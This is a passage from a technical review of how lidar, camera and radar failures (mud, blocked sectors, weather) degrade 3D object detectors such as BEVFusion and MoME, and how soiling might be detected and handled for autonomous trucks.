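| 28 of the 32 beams | About 88% | 66.9% | 41.2% | Zhang and colleagues |

Removing two-thirds of the lidar scan in one block lowered the score by about eight times as many percentage points as removing a similar share at random. If objects were evenly spread around the car, a detector that worked normally inside the remaining 120-degree sector and found nothing outside it would score a third of 66.9%, or about 22%. The model scored 20.2%, so it apparently detected almost nothing outside the sector, even though its cameras still had a clear view there.

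A mean score for the whole surroundings can also understate how serious a blocked sector is. By the same reasoning, losing the lidar data from the 60 degrees directly ahead would lower the fused model's score by about a sixth, from 68.5% to 57%. That is better than the 50.1% it scored with 90% of the points missing at random. But the truck would have no lidar data in its direction of travel, while the randomly thinned scan would still contain a few points from most nearby cars.

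Random thinning resembles bad weather more closely, because weather affects every direction. But fog weakens distant returns more than near ones, so thinning evenly probably removes too few points from distant objects. It also leaves out the false points that spray and snow create. nuScenes includes some scenes with real rain, where a lidar-only detector tested by Liu and colleagues scored 59.2%, compared with 62.9% in sunshine. In Kumar and colleagues' table, a drop of that size falls somewhere between removing 30% and 60% of the points, though the detector and the scenes were different. The 90% test therefore represents much worse weather than nuScenes contains.

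Bad weather also affects cameras and lidar together, but Kumar and colleagues never degraded both at once. Zhang and colleagues degraded both using simulated weather at five levels of severity. At the highest level, BEVFusion scored 50.0% in fog, 37.4% in rain and 0.5% in snow. The simulated snow removed real lidar points and added false ones.

The Limerick group has since written scripts that can test blocked sectors. *Occluded nuScenes* includes these scripts, which delete all lidar points on one side of the car or within a chosen angle, such as 30, 60 or 90 degrees. Its only detection result for BEVFusion is a fall from 56.6% to 48.6%, but the researchers don't say what damage caused it. The clean score of 56.6% matches none of those in their earlier study. It does match the camera-only score Liu and colleagues published for labelling road areas, so the table may be mislabelled.

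### Adding radar and changing the architecture

Radar could be a useful third source of data when dirt covers the cameras. Kumar, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion*, using Simple-BEV, a model that marks which parts of the grid contain vehicles. The dirt patterns again came from WoodScape. They scored the marked regions by intersection over union (IoU), an overlap ratio also used for boxes in many detection tests. These scores aren't comparable with mAP.

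| Sensors | Clean images | Soiled images | Percentage points lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 47.4% | 34.3% | 13.1 | 27.6% |
| Cameras and radar | 55.7% | 43.1% | 12.6 | 22.6% |
| Cameras and lidar | 60.8% | 50.3% | 10.5 | 17.2% |
| Cameras, radar and lidar | 64.5% | 54.5% | 10.0 | 15.5% |

The researchers emphasise that the relative drop shrinks as they add sensors, but this is mostly because the starting score is higher. Soiling lowered the score by 12.6 percentage points with radar and 13.1 without it, so radar improved the model generally but hardly protected it from dirt. The improvement is still worth having, because the model with radar and dirty cameras came within 5 percentage points of the camera-only model with clean ones.

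Lidar also compensated for dirty cameras much less in Simple-BEV than in BEVFusion, where soiling lowered the score by only 2.8 points. Simple-BEV may rely more on images because it records only whether each small box of space contains a lidar point, and because its task is different. How well one sensor compensates for another therefore depends on the model as well as the sensors.

The group compared several models in *Exploring Sensor Impact and Architectural Robustness in Adverse Weather on BEV Perception* (2025). With soiled cameras, BEVCar reached an IoU of 45.6% for vehicles, MMTraP 37.9% and CVT 36.0%. Models built on transformers, networks that learn which parts of their input to combine, performed better than those built on fixed geometry. But BEVCar is designed for cameras and radar, and CVT for cameras alone, so the radar may account for some of BEVCar's lead.

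The researchers also found signs that backward projection withstands dirt better than forward projection. BEVFusion uses forward projection, which estimates a distance for each image patch and places the patch's features there. If the patch is blurred, the features can end up in the wrong place. Backward projection starts from a grid cell and looks up where that cell would appear in each image, so it doesn't need to estimate distance.

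### A truck version of the experiment

A test for trucks would need recordings at highway speed with labels out to at least 250 m. TruckDrive has these, but BEVFusion would also need changes. Extending its camera distances to 250 m in half-metre steps would increase their number from 118 to 498.

The test should degrade each sensor's data separately, before the software merges it. The nuScenes car has only one lidar, so a blocked sector has no lidar coverage, whereas a truck's overlapping lidars may fill the gap. The car results could therefore overstate how much a blocked lidar would affect a truck. The test should also block neighbouring sensors together, because a single splash could cover several of them.

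Slides published by the Swedish research network ELLIIT (2025) show real contamination severely degrading a vehicle's sensor data within 8.5 seconds, or about 250 m of driving at 65 mph. Kumar and colleagues instead applied a fixed level of damage and detected objects without a tracker, although they plan to use sequences of frames in future. The toolkit by Possenti and colleagues has 27 lidar fault routines. It can apply a fault to a chosen run of consecutive frames and label each frame with the fault's type and severity. Engineers could use it to test whether a tracker keeps following the stopped car as mud builds up. They would also need to put real mud on a real lidar and check that the artificial mud removes the same points.

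The most useful result would be the distance at which the truck first reliably recognises a stopped car in its lane, measured separately for each blocked sensor and for models trained with and without damaged data. Engineers could calculate a safe speed directly from that distance, but not from mAP.

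## MoME and related detectors built to work when a sensor fails

BEVFusion mixes camera and lidar features before it looks for objects, so bad data from one type of sensor can spoil good data from the other. In *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) blacked out all of BEVFusion's camera images. It then scored 58.8%, below the 64.7% scored by a lidar-only version.

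Park and colleagues designed a detector called MoME to work even when a sensor fails. For each possible object, it selects camera data, lidar data or both.

### Three decoders and a router

MoME first processes the lidar and camera data separately. One neural network turns the lidar points into a 180 × 180 grid of features that extends 54 m from the car in each direction. Another divides each of the six camera images into 100 × 40 patches and extracts features from them.

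The detector then processes a set of object queries. Each query is a slot for one possible object and has a reference point in the 3D space around the car. A decoder gathers the features relevant to a query and uses them to estimate a box and a class. MoME has a camera decoder, a lidar decoder and a combined decoder that uses both sets of features. MoME builds on CMT, the detector from *Cross Modal Transformer* (2023), but CMT has only a combined decoder.

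Park and colleagues tried running all three decoders and keeping the most confident answer. This scored 33.4% on undamaged data, less than half of CMT's score. The decoders had learned separately, so their confidence scores weren't comparable, and a badly placed box could outrank a well-placed one.

MoME instead uses a router, a small network that picks a decoder before any decoding takes place:

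1. It projects the query's reference point onto the lidar grid and takes the features from the surrounding 5 × 5 cells, a square 3 m across.
2. It projects the same point onto the camera image that contains it and takes the features from 15 × 15 patches.
3. From these two windows, it calculates a probability for each decoder. The three probabilities add up to 100%.
4. It sends the query to the decoder with the highest probability, and the other two ignore it.

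MoME uses only one decoder for each query, so it takes 274 ms per frame, 4 ms more than CMT. Running all three decoders takes 310 ms.

The team trained the decoders on undamaged data, then froze them and trained the router. They removed all the lidar data from a third of the router's training examples, all the images from another third, and nothing from the rest. They trained the router to send every query to the camera decoder when the lidar data was missing, to the lidar decoder when the images were missing, and to the combined decoder otherwise. The router therefore learned to recognise which sensor's data, if any, was missing, which doesn't always identify the decoder that would draw the best box.

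### Two cars and a muddy lidar

Suppose mud blocks a 60-degree sector on the right of the lidar's view. One car is 20 m away in the middle of that sector, and another is 20 m straight ahead.

For the car on the right, the lidar window is empty but the image window shows a car. This resembles the training examples without lidar, so the router should choose the camera decoder. That decoder doesn't use lidar features, so the gap can't affect its output, but it has to estimate the car's distance from the image. The car ahead has normal data in both windows and goes to the combined decoder, which can use the lidar's distance measurement.

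A car at the edge of the muddy sector is harder to handle. At 20 m, the lidar window spans about 9 degrees, so it may contain points from only half of the car, but the router still has to pick a single decoder.

Park and colleagues' routing figures suggest that the router responds to local data. It sent 94% of queries to the combined decoder when nothing was wrong, 8% when there was no lidar data, and 38% when lidar covered only a third of the surroundings. If queries are evenly spread, a router that responds to local data should send the combined decoder 94% of those in the covered third and 8% of the rest, or about 37% overall.

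The small windows are essential for this. With the lidar's view narrowed to 120 degrees, MoME scored 50.6%, while a version whose router could draw on features from anywhere scored 25.7%. With no lidar data at all, the two versions scored almost the same, because every query then needed the same decoder.

### Scores for six failures

The team simulated six sensor failures on nuScenes. Five come from the nuScenes-R benchmark: removing all lidar points, narrowing the lidar's view to the 120 degrees ahead, deleting lidar points from objects at a rate of 50%, blacking out all six cameras, and putting mud-shaped masks over the images. The sixth cuts the lidar from 32 beams to 4. The table gives each detector's mAP.

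| Failure | BEVFusion | CMT | MoME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 70.3% | 71.2% |
| No lidar data | 0.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Lidar view of 120 degrees | 22.0% | 43.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 lidar beams | 46.4% | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| Object points missing | 63.2% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| No camera images | 58.8% | 61.7% | 63.6% |
| Mud masks on cameras | 64.8% | 65.0% | 65.6% |

MoME's biggest gains over BEVFusion are 42 points with no lidar data and 29 points with the narrowed view. CMT achieves most of both gains without a router, 38 and 22 points respectively. The router helps most with the narrowed view, where different objects need different decoders, and makes little difference with the mud masks.

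When the lidar's view was narrowed, MoME came close to camera-level performance outside the sector the lidar still covered. BEVFusion detects almost nothing there. If MoME scored 71.2% in the third of the surroundings with lidar data and 42.5% elsewhere, its average would be about 52%, slightly above the measured 50.6%.

Other groups have reproduced these results fairly closely. Zhang and colleagues measured 40.6% for MoME without lidar data and 48.6% with the narrowed view. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, measured 42.4% and 48.2%. The test with missing object points is less dependable, because Zhang and colleagues measured 34.3% for BEVFusion while Park and colleagues measured 63.2%. The gap may arise because one group removed half the points on every object and the other removed all the points on half of the objects.

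Park and colleagues also used nuScenes-C, a benchmark that simulates 27 kinds of problems, including bad weather, sensor noise and misalignment. In its simulated fog, MoME scored 67.9%, CMT 66.3% and BEVFusion 54.1%. MoME sent 99% of the queries to the combined decoder, so routing explains little of its lead over CMT in this test.

### Hiding sensors during training

The simplest way to prepare a detector for lost sensors is to hide a sensor type at random during training. This makes CMT much more robust than BEVFusion. According to *Cross Modal Transformer*, CMT scored 0.0% on images alone and 48.7% on lidar alone after ordinary training, but 38.3% and 61.7% after training with sensors hidden at random. Its accuracy with both sensor types working also rose, from 69.1% to 70.3%, and the method adds no computing time on the road.

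The same kind of training worked much less well for BEVFusion, so Zhang and colleagues gave it a second way to place image features on the grid, one that doesn't depend on lidar, and a router that mixes the results of both. This version, Grace-BEV, scored 68.3% on clean data and 32.8% without lidar. The team also varied which sensors it hid:

| Share of training examples without lidar / without cameras | Score without lidar | Score without cameras |
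|---|---|---|
| 0% / 50% | 5.2% | 60.8% |
| 25% / 25% | 32.8% | 63.6% |
| 50% / 0% | 32.0% | 34.8% |

So even a detector with a separate fallback for lost lidar hardly used it unless training had included that loss.

MetaBEV is trained with sensor inputs hidden, and its fusion stage can use whichever features are available. In Park and colleagues' comparison, it scored 68.0% on clean data and 39.0% without lidar. UniBEV uses the same method to build its camera and lidar grids so that their features match more closely. It scored 35.0% without lidar, but its clean score was 64.2%, about 4 points below BEVFusion's.

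Hiding a whole sensor type is also a crude imitation of mud, which usually covers only part of the view. *CCF* (2026) reports that hiding a whole sensor type brought limited gains, and that hiding complementary parts of the camera and lidar data worked better.

### Weighting each sensor by its reliability

ReliFusion estimates how reliable each type of sensor is and weights its data accordingly. Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection*, trained it to produce similar descriptions from undamaged camera and lidar data of the same scene, and dissimilar ones when either was corrupted. ReliFusion uses these descriptions to calculate a confidence score between 0 and 1 for the lidar and another for the cameras, then multiplies each one's contribution by its score. It also combines features from several frames, which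 helps when data is missing from the current one.

| Lidar's field of view | BEVFusion (Liang and colleagues) | ReliFusion |
|---|---|---|
| 180 degrees | 46.4% | 52.4% |
| 120 degrees | 41.5% | 44.9% |
| No lidar data | 12.4% | 24.6% |

This comparison uses the other detector named BEVFusion, which was trained on narrowed views and is therefore a much stronger baseline than the one in MoME's table. When Sadeghian and colleagues removed the reliability scores that ReliFusion uses for weighting, its result at 120 degrees fell 4.6 points, from 44.9% to 40.3%.

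ReliFusion was more accurate on clean data with the weighting (70.6%) than without it (68.3%). But one table lists the 70.6% as a result on the nuScenes test set, while another puts it beside competitors' results on the validation set, so ReliFusion's lead over them on clean data is uncertain. Sadeghian and colleagues don't report computing time.

A single confidence score for all the lidar data works poorly when only part of the view is blocked. If the score drops, ReliFusion discounts good measurements of the car ahead, and if it stays high, ReliFusion gives the empty sector too much weight. This may be one reason ReliFusion scored lower than MoME with the same 120-degree view, although the two detectors differ in many other ways.

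### Adding a repair module

Retraining a whole detector means testing it all over again. Two modules published in March 2026 leave the existing detector unchanged and train only an added part.

*ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) stores the features from the last six frames and uses a trained network to predict the current ones from them. If a camera or lidar frame doesn't arrive, the detector uses the prediction. Another network estimates how uncertain each part of the prediction is and gives the uncertain parts less weight.

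In its main test, the ModalPatch team dropped camera and lidar frames independently. At a drop rate of 30%, both are missing in 9% of frames, a case for which MoME has no suitable decoder. ModalPatch raised BEVFusion's score at this rate from 43.3% to 50.6%. Accuracy with complete data stayed the same because the module leaves the features alone when nothing is missing. Average speed across four detectors fell from 5.33 to 4.90 frames per second.

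The gain for CMT was larger, from 42.9% to 58.8%. But the copy of CMT that Li and colleagues used scored only 0.3% on images alone, so it had probably not learned to work without lidar. Training CMT with sensors hidden might have provided much of the same benefit.

ModalPatch is designed for brief interruptions. After six missing frames in a row, its memory for that sensor contains only its own predictions, and it can't predict a pedestrian who steps out while both sensors are down. It also doesn't help with a muddy lens, because the camera is still sending images.

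*Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* describes a module that compensates for damaged sensor data. It works on BEVFusion's grid after the camera and lidar features have been merged. It first corrects shifts that affect the whole grid, such as those caused by darkness. Then it estimates how reliable each cell is and adds learned corrections where reliability is low. In severe simulated low light, the module raised BEVFusion's score from 58.8% to 63.2%. The score on clean data rose from 69.2% to 69.5%, and processing time increased from 70.9 to 76.6 ms per frame.

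The developers also tried the stabiliser on 200 frames from their own car, which had one camera and one lidar. With it, BEVFusion's score rose from 32.9% to 35.3% by day and from 24.1% to 29.2% at night. The sample is small, but tests on real recordings from a different vehicle are rare.

Correcting sensor features helps less when a detector already handles sensor failures. Thai and colleagues added a module to MoME that corrects camera and lidar features before the decoders use them. Averaged over six failures, the score rose from 57.0% to 57.5%, but the score without failures fell from 71.2% to 70.7%. With no lidar data, the result got slightly worse because there was no lidar data to correct.

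### Failures that training didn't include

Engineers can't list every way dirt, damage and weather will affect a sensor, so it matters how well these methods handle failures they weren't trained for. Ding and colleagues compared detectors' scores when the lidar covered only 120 degrees, with and without training on narrowed views. MetaBEV scored 42.7% with the training and 23.3% without it, in each case only 1 or 2 points more than Liang and colleagues' BEVFusion. The training therefore raised scores far more than MetaBEV's design did.

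Ding and colleagues' own detector separates features that cameras and lidar share from those specific to one of them. It scored 29.6% when trained only on clean data, so design can help with an unfamiliar failure, but that was far below the 45.2% it reached when its training included the failure.

MoME's result is more encouraging, because its router had only ever seen a whole sensor type disappear and still handled a partly missing lidar view. The stabiliser's developers then tested MoME on damaged images, with much worse results:

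| Camera images | BEVFusion | MoME |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 69.2% | 72.1% |
| All missing | 62.6% | 63.8% |
| Heavy rain on the lenses | 60.0% | 50.7% |
| Severe low light | 58.8% | 44.6% |

MoME did worse than plain BEVFusion in the last two rows. The stabiliser did better than both, but its training included simulated rain and low light, so the comparison with MoME isn't fair.

MoME therefore seems to cope with an unfamiliar failure when data is missing, and to do badly when the data is present but misleading.

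### Can the router be confidently wrong?

In low light, MoME scored 19 points less than it did with no images. Its lidar decoder doesn't use images, so MoME would have scored about 63.8% even in low light if it had sent every query there. The router must have sent many queries to decoders that used the dark images.

MoME can also score lower with badly degraded lidar data than with none. In Park and colleagues' tests, it scored 30.5% with one lidar beam left and 42.5% with the lidar data removed. When Thai and colleagues simulated crosstalk, in which interference between lidars creates false points, MoME's score fell to 10.8%, whereas ignoring the lidar would have given about 42%. Their version of crosstalk may be unusually damaging to MoME, since a heavy version in Ding and colleagues' tests lowered BEVFusion's score by only about 10 points.

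The router's training probably explains these mistakes. The training included only healthy sensors and completely missing ones, and a dim or rain-streaked image looks more like a healthy image than like a black one. In real night scenes from nuScenes, the router sent 99% of queries to the combined decoder. With the mud masks, it sent just 15% to the lidar decoder.

These results show that the router can choose wrongly, but Park and colleagues don't publish the probabilities behind its choices. Those probabilities were probably high, because the three always add up to 100%, with no option for "none of these is reliable", and training rewarded the router for giving one decoder a high probability on clear-cut examples. A 99% probability for the combined decoder doesn't mean a 99% chance that both sensors are working properly.

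Zhang and colleagues describe the weight set by Grace-BEV's router as learned to improve detection, not as a calibrated measure of the lidar's condition. On clean data, the router gave an average weight of 0.81 to image features placed with the help of lidar. With no lidar data at all, the weight was still 0.49. A wrong weight can make detection fail almost completely. With a few lidar beams left, Grace-BEV scored 46.9%, but it scored 0.1% when the researchers forced it to use only the lidar-guided features.

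*SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) also gives a similar router an estimate of scene-wide conditions, such as the weather and time of day, which could help it detect that every image is dark. But the router still learns from damage the researchers chose in advance, so it too could respond wrongly to unfamiliar damage. These routers' outputs therefore can't replace a separate check for dirty sensors.

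### From 54 m to truck distances

All of these detectors were developed on car data, and MoME's lidar grid ends 54 m from the car, well short of a loaded truck's stopping distance. Extending the grid to 250 m in every direction would require 21 times as many cells of the same size. MoME already takes 274 ms to process each frame on the researchers' hardware, and a truck at highway speed travels 8 m in that time.

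Distance could also cause routing errors. Even a clean lidar returns few points from a car 170 m away, so the lidar window around it may look much like one in a blocked sector. Park and colleagues suspect that sparse points are why the router sends 6% of queries to the camera decoder when nothing is wrong. On a highway, the router might send queries for most distant vehicles there, and the camera decoder would have to estimate their distance from images, which was the main weakness of camera-only detection in TruckDrive. To distinguish a distant car from a dirty lidar, a truck's router would have to learn how many points to expect at each distance.

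## Detecting dirt on cameras and lidars: NVIDIA's network and the Michigan vehicle trials

An area with no lidar points can mean that the road is clear or that mud covers part of the lidar's window. Software that only lists objects produces an empty list in both cases, so a blocked direction can look like the safest one.

*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) defines the space that planning software should treat as hidden. If O is the space that objects occupy and V is the space in the vehicle's view, the hidden space H is everything that belongs to neither:

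H = (not O) and (not V)

Systems with lidar often use a neural network to find objects, then trace rays outwards from the vehicle to work out V. This works when a lorry hides a car, because the rays stop at the lorry. But if mud on the lidar hides the car, the network finds nothing in that direction, and the rays continue to the lidar's maximum range. The software then counts the car's position as visible and empty.

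Starting from the raw points avoids this mistake. One method in *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) takes the farthest point that the lidar returns in each direction as the edge of its view. Mud leaves no points, so the view in that direction shrinks to nothing. *Categorized Grid and Unknown Space Causes for LiDAR-based Dynamic Occupancy Grids* (2024) also describes how to find out why parts of a lidar map are unknown, by comparing the sensor's field of view, the space it measured and the areas behind obstacles. If the lidar hasn't measured a place that is within its field of view and not behind an obstacle, a dirty window is one possible reason.

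### Five clues and their false alarms

Software can look for several signs of dirt in the data, but each has other causes.

| Clue | Effect of dirt | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Image sharpness | Edges blur | Fog, darkness, or a plain surface such as snow |
| Fixed patches | Part of the image stays the same while the scene moves | The truck's own bodywork, or a vehicle ahead travelling at the same speed |
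| Reflections from the lidar window | Light returns from almost zero distance | Raindrops or fog just in front of the lidar |
| Missing ground returns | Points on the road disappear | Wet or dark asphalt, or fog |
| Disagreement between overlapping sensors | One detects an object and the other doesn't | A vehicle that hides the object from only one of them |

Fog can trigger both lidar clues at once. In dry weather, a lidar's nearest return usually comes from the ground, according to *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023). In rain and fog, it comes from droplets much closer to the sensor. Thick fog also produces a ring of points around the lidar and stops its beams from reaching the road farther away. Seeing both clues together therefore doesn't prove that the window is dirty. Which directions are affected is more informative, because fog affects all of them and a splash of mud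 usually affects only some.

Checking for missing ground returns is also a poor way to detect dirt blocking the beams that matter most on a highway. If a lidar is 3 m above the road, a beam that hits the ground 20 m away points about 8.5 degrees down, while one that hits it 170 m away points only 1 degree down. A streak of dirt across the nearly horizontal beams could hide a distant car without affecting the nearby ground returns.

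A simple calculation shows how much one clue is worth. Suppose mud blocks a particular sector of the window 0.1% of the time and always removes the ground returns there. Suppose wet asphalt or something similar removes them 1% of the time when the window is clean. After one empty scan, the probability of a blockage is:

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 9%

More empty scans add little, because a road can stay wet for miles. A second lidar with a view of the same stretch of road helps more. If it returns ground points in 95% of cases where mud covers the first lidar, but in only 5% of cases where a wet road is the cause, then finding those points raises the probability of mud to about 66%. The comparison has to account for the lidars' different viewpoints. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* notes that ignoring moving obstacles leads to wrong estimates of what a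 sensor can view, and so to mismatches in fusion. If one splash covers both lidars, both scans are empty, and comparing them no longer helps distinguish mud from a wet road.

Detecting the dirt directly would avoid most of these confusions. The patent text *Surface fouling detection* describes sensing water or dirt on the window itself and using that to start a wiper or spray. Researchers at the University of Bologna are developing a system that continually monitors a lidar for contamination, using software that runs close to the sensor, according to LiDAR News' *TinyLid*.

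### ClearSightNet's two kinds of blindness

NVIDIA's ClearSightNet, which Bajpayee describes in *DRIVE Labs*, is a neural network that finds the unusable parts of a camera image. NVIDIA released this earlier design with DRIVE Software 9.0 for the Xavier processor, but it makes a distinction that a truck still needs.

The network marks image regions as fully blocked when mud, dust or snow covers them or the sun saturates the pixels. It marks others as having reduced visibility, for example because of heavy rain, water droplets, glare or fog. It also calculates the percentage of the image affected. The vehicle can use this information to prevent automated driving from starting, request a lens cleaning, or adjust its confidence in the camera's detections.

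The distinction between reduced visibility and full blockage matters most when a tracker decides whether to drop a car that the camera has stopped detecting. A tracker that assumes the camera's detector still finds 90% of cars can drop a real car after three misses in a row. In a region with reduced visibility, the detector might find only 40%, and three misses would lower a 99% probability that the car exists only to 96%. In a fully blocked region, misses are not evidence that the car is gone, so the probability should stay at 99%. Treating rain as a full blockage would make the truck discard any detections the camera still made.

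The two categories are less useful for choosing a remedy, because each includes some problems that washing can fix and some that it can't. Full blockage covers both mud and sun glare, and reduced visibility covers both droplets on the lens and fog. To decide whether to wash, the truck would need a further check, such as whether the patch stays in the same place in the image as the road bends.

The percentage can also be misleading, because a stopped car at 170 m looks so small that a speck covering far less than 1% of the camera image can hide it. *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* tested several detectors on six simulated traffic scenes, each with a clean image and ten increasingly muddy ones. Detection got worse as the mud spread, but it also depended on where the mud was. Mud near the centre of the image was especially harmful,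 and distant traffic often appears there on a straight road.

ClearSightNet takes about 1.3 ms per image on Xavier's built-in graphics processor and 0.7 ms on a separate one. Even one at a time, it could process an image from each of a truck's eleven cameras in about 14 ms on the built-in processor. Bajpayee gives no figures for how often the network misses dirt or raises a false alarm.

Academic groups have also published several detectors. Kumar and colleagues describe SoilingNet, which recognises different types of dirt, and TiledSoilingNet, a more fine-grained version for the small computers in cars. They report that DirtyGAN, which generates artificial dirt for training, improved soiling detection accuracy by 18%.

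Training on artificial dirt can help, but a detector can learn to recognise the imitation and fail on real dirt. Two theses from Mississippi State University worked on detecting blocked lenses. In *Beyond clear paths*, Kutch (2024) addressed the problem of artificial dirt by varying the style of the training images and testing on a new set of images with natural soiling. In *Towards clearer paths*, Harvel (2024) used one network to decide whether a lens was obstructed, a second to outline the obstruction and a third to fill in the missing part of the picture. Filling it in may help software that can't cope with gaps, but the result is a guess, and it could show empty road where there is a stopped car. The truck should therefore keep treating that part of the picture as hidden.

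### Lidar behind damaged covers

A truck needs to detect a blockage and also know how much sensing it has lost. In tests for NHTSA that provide some of the clearest measurements of this loss, Stowe and colleagues placed acrylic panels about 2 mm thick in front of lidars on a test car and counted the points returned by another car. They sandblasted panels to imitate pits and scratches, used sealant to imitate tree sap, and used tinted film to reduce the light passing through.

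| Lidar and damage | Distance | Points, undamaged | Points, damaged | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128-beam, heavy sandblasting | 13 m | 2,050 | 62 | 97% |
| Solid-state, heavy sealant | 13 m | 666 | 425 | 36% |
| Solid-state, heavy sealant, second comparison | 13 m | 495 | 303 | 39% |
| Solid-state, light tint | 13 m | 495 | 172 | 65% |
| Solid-state, light sandblasting | 20 m | About 270 | About 150 | 44% |

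The table gives two undamaged results for the solid-state lidar at 13 m, 666 and 495 points, so small differences mean little. But the loss from heavy sealant was similar in both comparisons. The lidar recorded 428 points with light sealant and 454 with medium, so a thicker layer didn't always do more harm.

Through the heavily sandblasted cover, the lidar still got 62 points from a car 13 m away, enough to detect it. But the number of points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance, so at 170 m the same lidar would get about 12 points from the car through a clean cover and fewer than one through the damaged cover. The real result would probably be worse, because the average strength of the returns also fell, from 24.1 to 4.9, and the weakest returns would be lost first. A lidar could therefore pass a check on nearby objects and still be useless at the distance a truck needs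 to stop.

These panels represent lasting damage rather than fresh mud, but other laboratories have tested contamination more directly. Driving Vision News describes a team in Graz, Austria, that put various kinds of dirt on a lidar cover and counted the reflections from a target over a fixed time. TechWorks' *LiDAR noise factor testing* (2026) covers experiments that applied clear and muddy water droplets directly to automotive lidars, a closer match to the spray from a passing lorry.

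Water affects each type of sensor differently. In *All Weather Perception* (2016), a lidar could still work through a wet cover, but a camera's detector could no longer recognise pedestrians and cars through a wet lens. Radar tolerated water on its surface, although ice and packed snow from highway driving could disable it. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association is more pessimistic about water on radar. Evertiq's *New research highlights radar sensor risks in harsh environments* (2025) reports a finding from Halmstad University in Sweden that moist dust weakens radar signals far more than dry dust. A weak spray that wets the dust without removing it might therefore weaken the signal further for a while.

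### Emergency braking with a covered radar

Stowe and colleagues also tested three production cars with both a camera and a radar. They left the camera clear, put panels with different materials in front of the radar, and drove each car at 25 mph towards a soft dummy car. Two cars warned the driver and braked in every test. The third did neither with 6 of its 14 panels, including the thickest layer of spruce needles and the two thicker layers of blacktop.

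Adaptive cruise control kept working on all three cars with every panel. The researchers suggest that the camera helped and that the system had more time to detect the vehicle ahead. A driver using cruise control would have had no hint that emergency braking had stopped working.

The warnings didn't match the failures well. When the researchers put the thickest layer of steel-reinforced epoxy over the failing car's radar and repeated the test, the car took about three runs, or 15 minutes, to report a fault. At 65 mph, a truck covers 16 miles in that time. Another car reported errors even though its emergency braking still worked, and the last one never reported any.

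Manufacturers told the researchers that they switch off a driver-assistance feature if a health check finds degraded performance, because the driver is responsible for driving safely. A driverless truck has no one in the cab to take over, so its software has to determine what the truck can still do with the remaining data.

### The Michigan and Mississippi State trials

The University of Michigan and Mississippi State University tried to answer that question for lidar by building a system. The Automotive Research Center's *Adaptive Trajectory Planning in Response to Partial Loss of Sensor Data* describes the project, which ran from 2023 to June 2024 with the US Army as a partner. Mississippi State already had networks for finding dirt in camera images, and Michigan had planning software for driving off-road vehicles at their limits on soft soil. The teams extended the dirt detection to lidar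 and connected it to the planning software.

The project set out to measure and simulate how soiling removes lidar data, then to estimate the loss while the vehicle was driving. It expresses the loss as a reduced field of view, which the planner uses to choose a speed and heading that lower the risk and point the working part of the lidar at places the vehicle hasn't yet observed.

The project's example has two walls, each with an opening, between the vehicle and its goal. With a clean lidar, the vehicle immediately detects free space through the first opening, drives towards it, and then finds the second. With part of the lidar blocked, the sequence changes:

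1. The software recognises the blockage and marks the space behind it as unknown.
2. The planner steers the vehicle so that the working part of the lidar sweeps across that space and finds the first opening.
3. The vehicle turns towards the opening, which may now fall in the blocked part of the view. It relies on a map of free and occupied space that it has built up along the way.
4. As it passes through, the lidar sweeps from right to left across the second wall and finds the other opening.

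This follows a principle that Goretkin, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2019) set out in *Look before you sweep*. They plan paths for robots with a narrow or obstructed view so that no part of the robot moves into space the sensor hasn't observed.

The teams tested their system in simulation and on Polaris MRZRs, light off-road vehicles, at both universities. They presented the work in June 2024 as "What's a Little Dirt in the Eye?", according to the programme in the Automotive Research Center's *2024 ARC Annual Review* (2024). The project summary reports "significant navigational robustness improvements" but gives no soiling patterns, speeds, number of runs or success rates. The trials therefore show that detection, estimation and replanning can work together on a real vehicle, but not how large the improvement was or how often the system failed.

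A highway truck couldn't steer this way to see around dirt on its lidar. If mud blocks the middle 30 degrees of the lidar's view, the vehicle has to turn by at least 15 degrees to bring the road ahead back into view. At that angle, an off-road vehicle at walking pace (1.4 m/s) would drift sideways at about 0.4 m/s, but a truck at 65 mph would move sideways at 7.5 m/s and cross a whole lane in half a second.

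The estimate of the reduced view and, within limits, the map are much easier to transfer. A map from three seconds ago is still right about where a wall is, but a car may since have entered a lane it shows as empty. On a highway, the truck can apply the same principle by never going too fast to stop within the road it has checked.

### Does cleaning restore the view?

Developers rely on cleaning to keep such restrictions brief. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) states that automated cleaning and heating elements keep its cars' sensors clear, so the cars can keep carrying passengers without pulling over. Neither Waymo nor Aurora publishes how much of a sensor's range returns after cleaning, for each type of dirt and number of attempts, which would show whether cleaning does keep the restrictions brief.

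Such a figure requires dirt that is the same in every test. Jinhyeok (2026), in *Design and Performance Evaluation of a Dust Contamination Simulation Test Apparatus*, describes a machine that applies dust to automotive cameras for this purpose, and reports that it can make contamination and cleaning tests more accurate and repeatable. Some sensor designs need less cleaning than others. *All Weather Perception* found that a spinning lidar stayed fairly clean because its rotation and the wind threw off water.

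A wash can also serve as a test. If the sensor's data improves straight afterwards, the problem was probably on the window. If not, the cause may be fog, a wet road, dried mud or permanent damage. In the NHTSA tests, for example, washing the heavily sandblasted cover wouldn't have restored the missing 97% of the points.

### Clean, slow down or stop?

*Real-Time Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Performance Assessment in Adverse Weather Conditions* proposes reporting sensor degradation to the fusion and path-planning software so that the vehicle can change its behaviour. The right change depends on how the data is lost as well as how much. Suppose a truck's main lidar covers 120 degrees ahead and normally recognises a stopped car at 300 m, while its cameras and radar recognise one at 120 m. The lidar could lose a quarter of its data in several ways. The speeds below assume a 1-second delay, braking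 at 3 m/s² and twice the stopping distance on a wet road.

| Data lost | Range for a stopped car ahead | Highest speed, dry road | Highest speed, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
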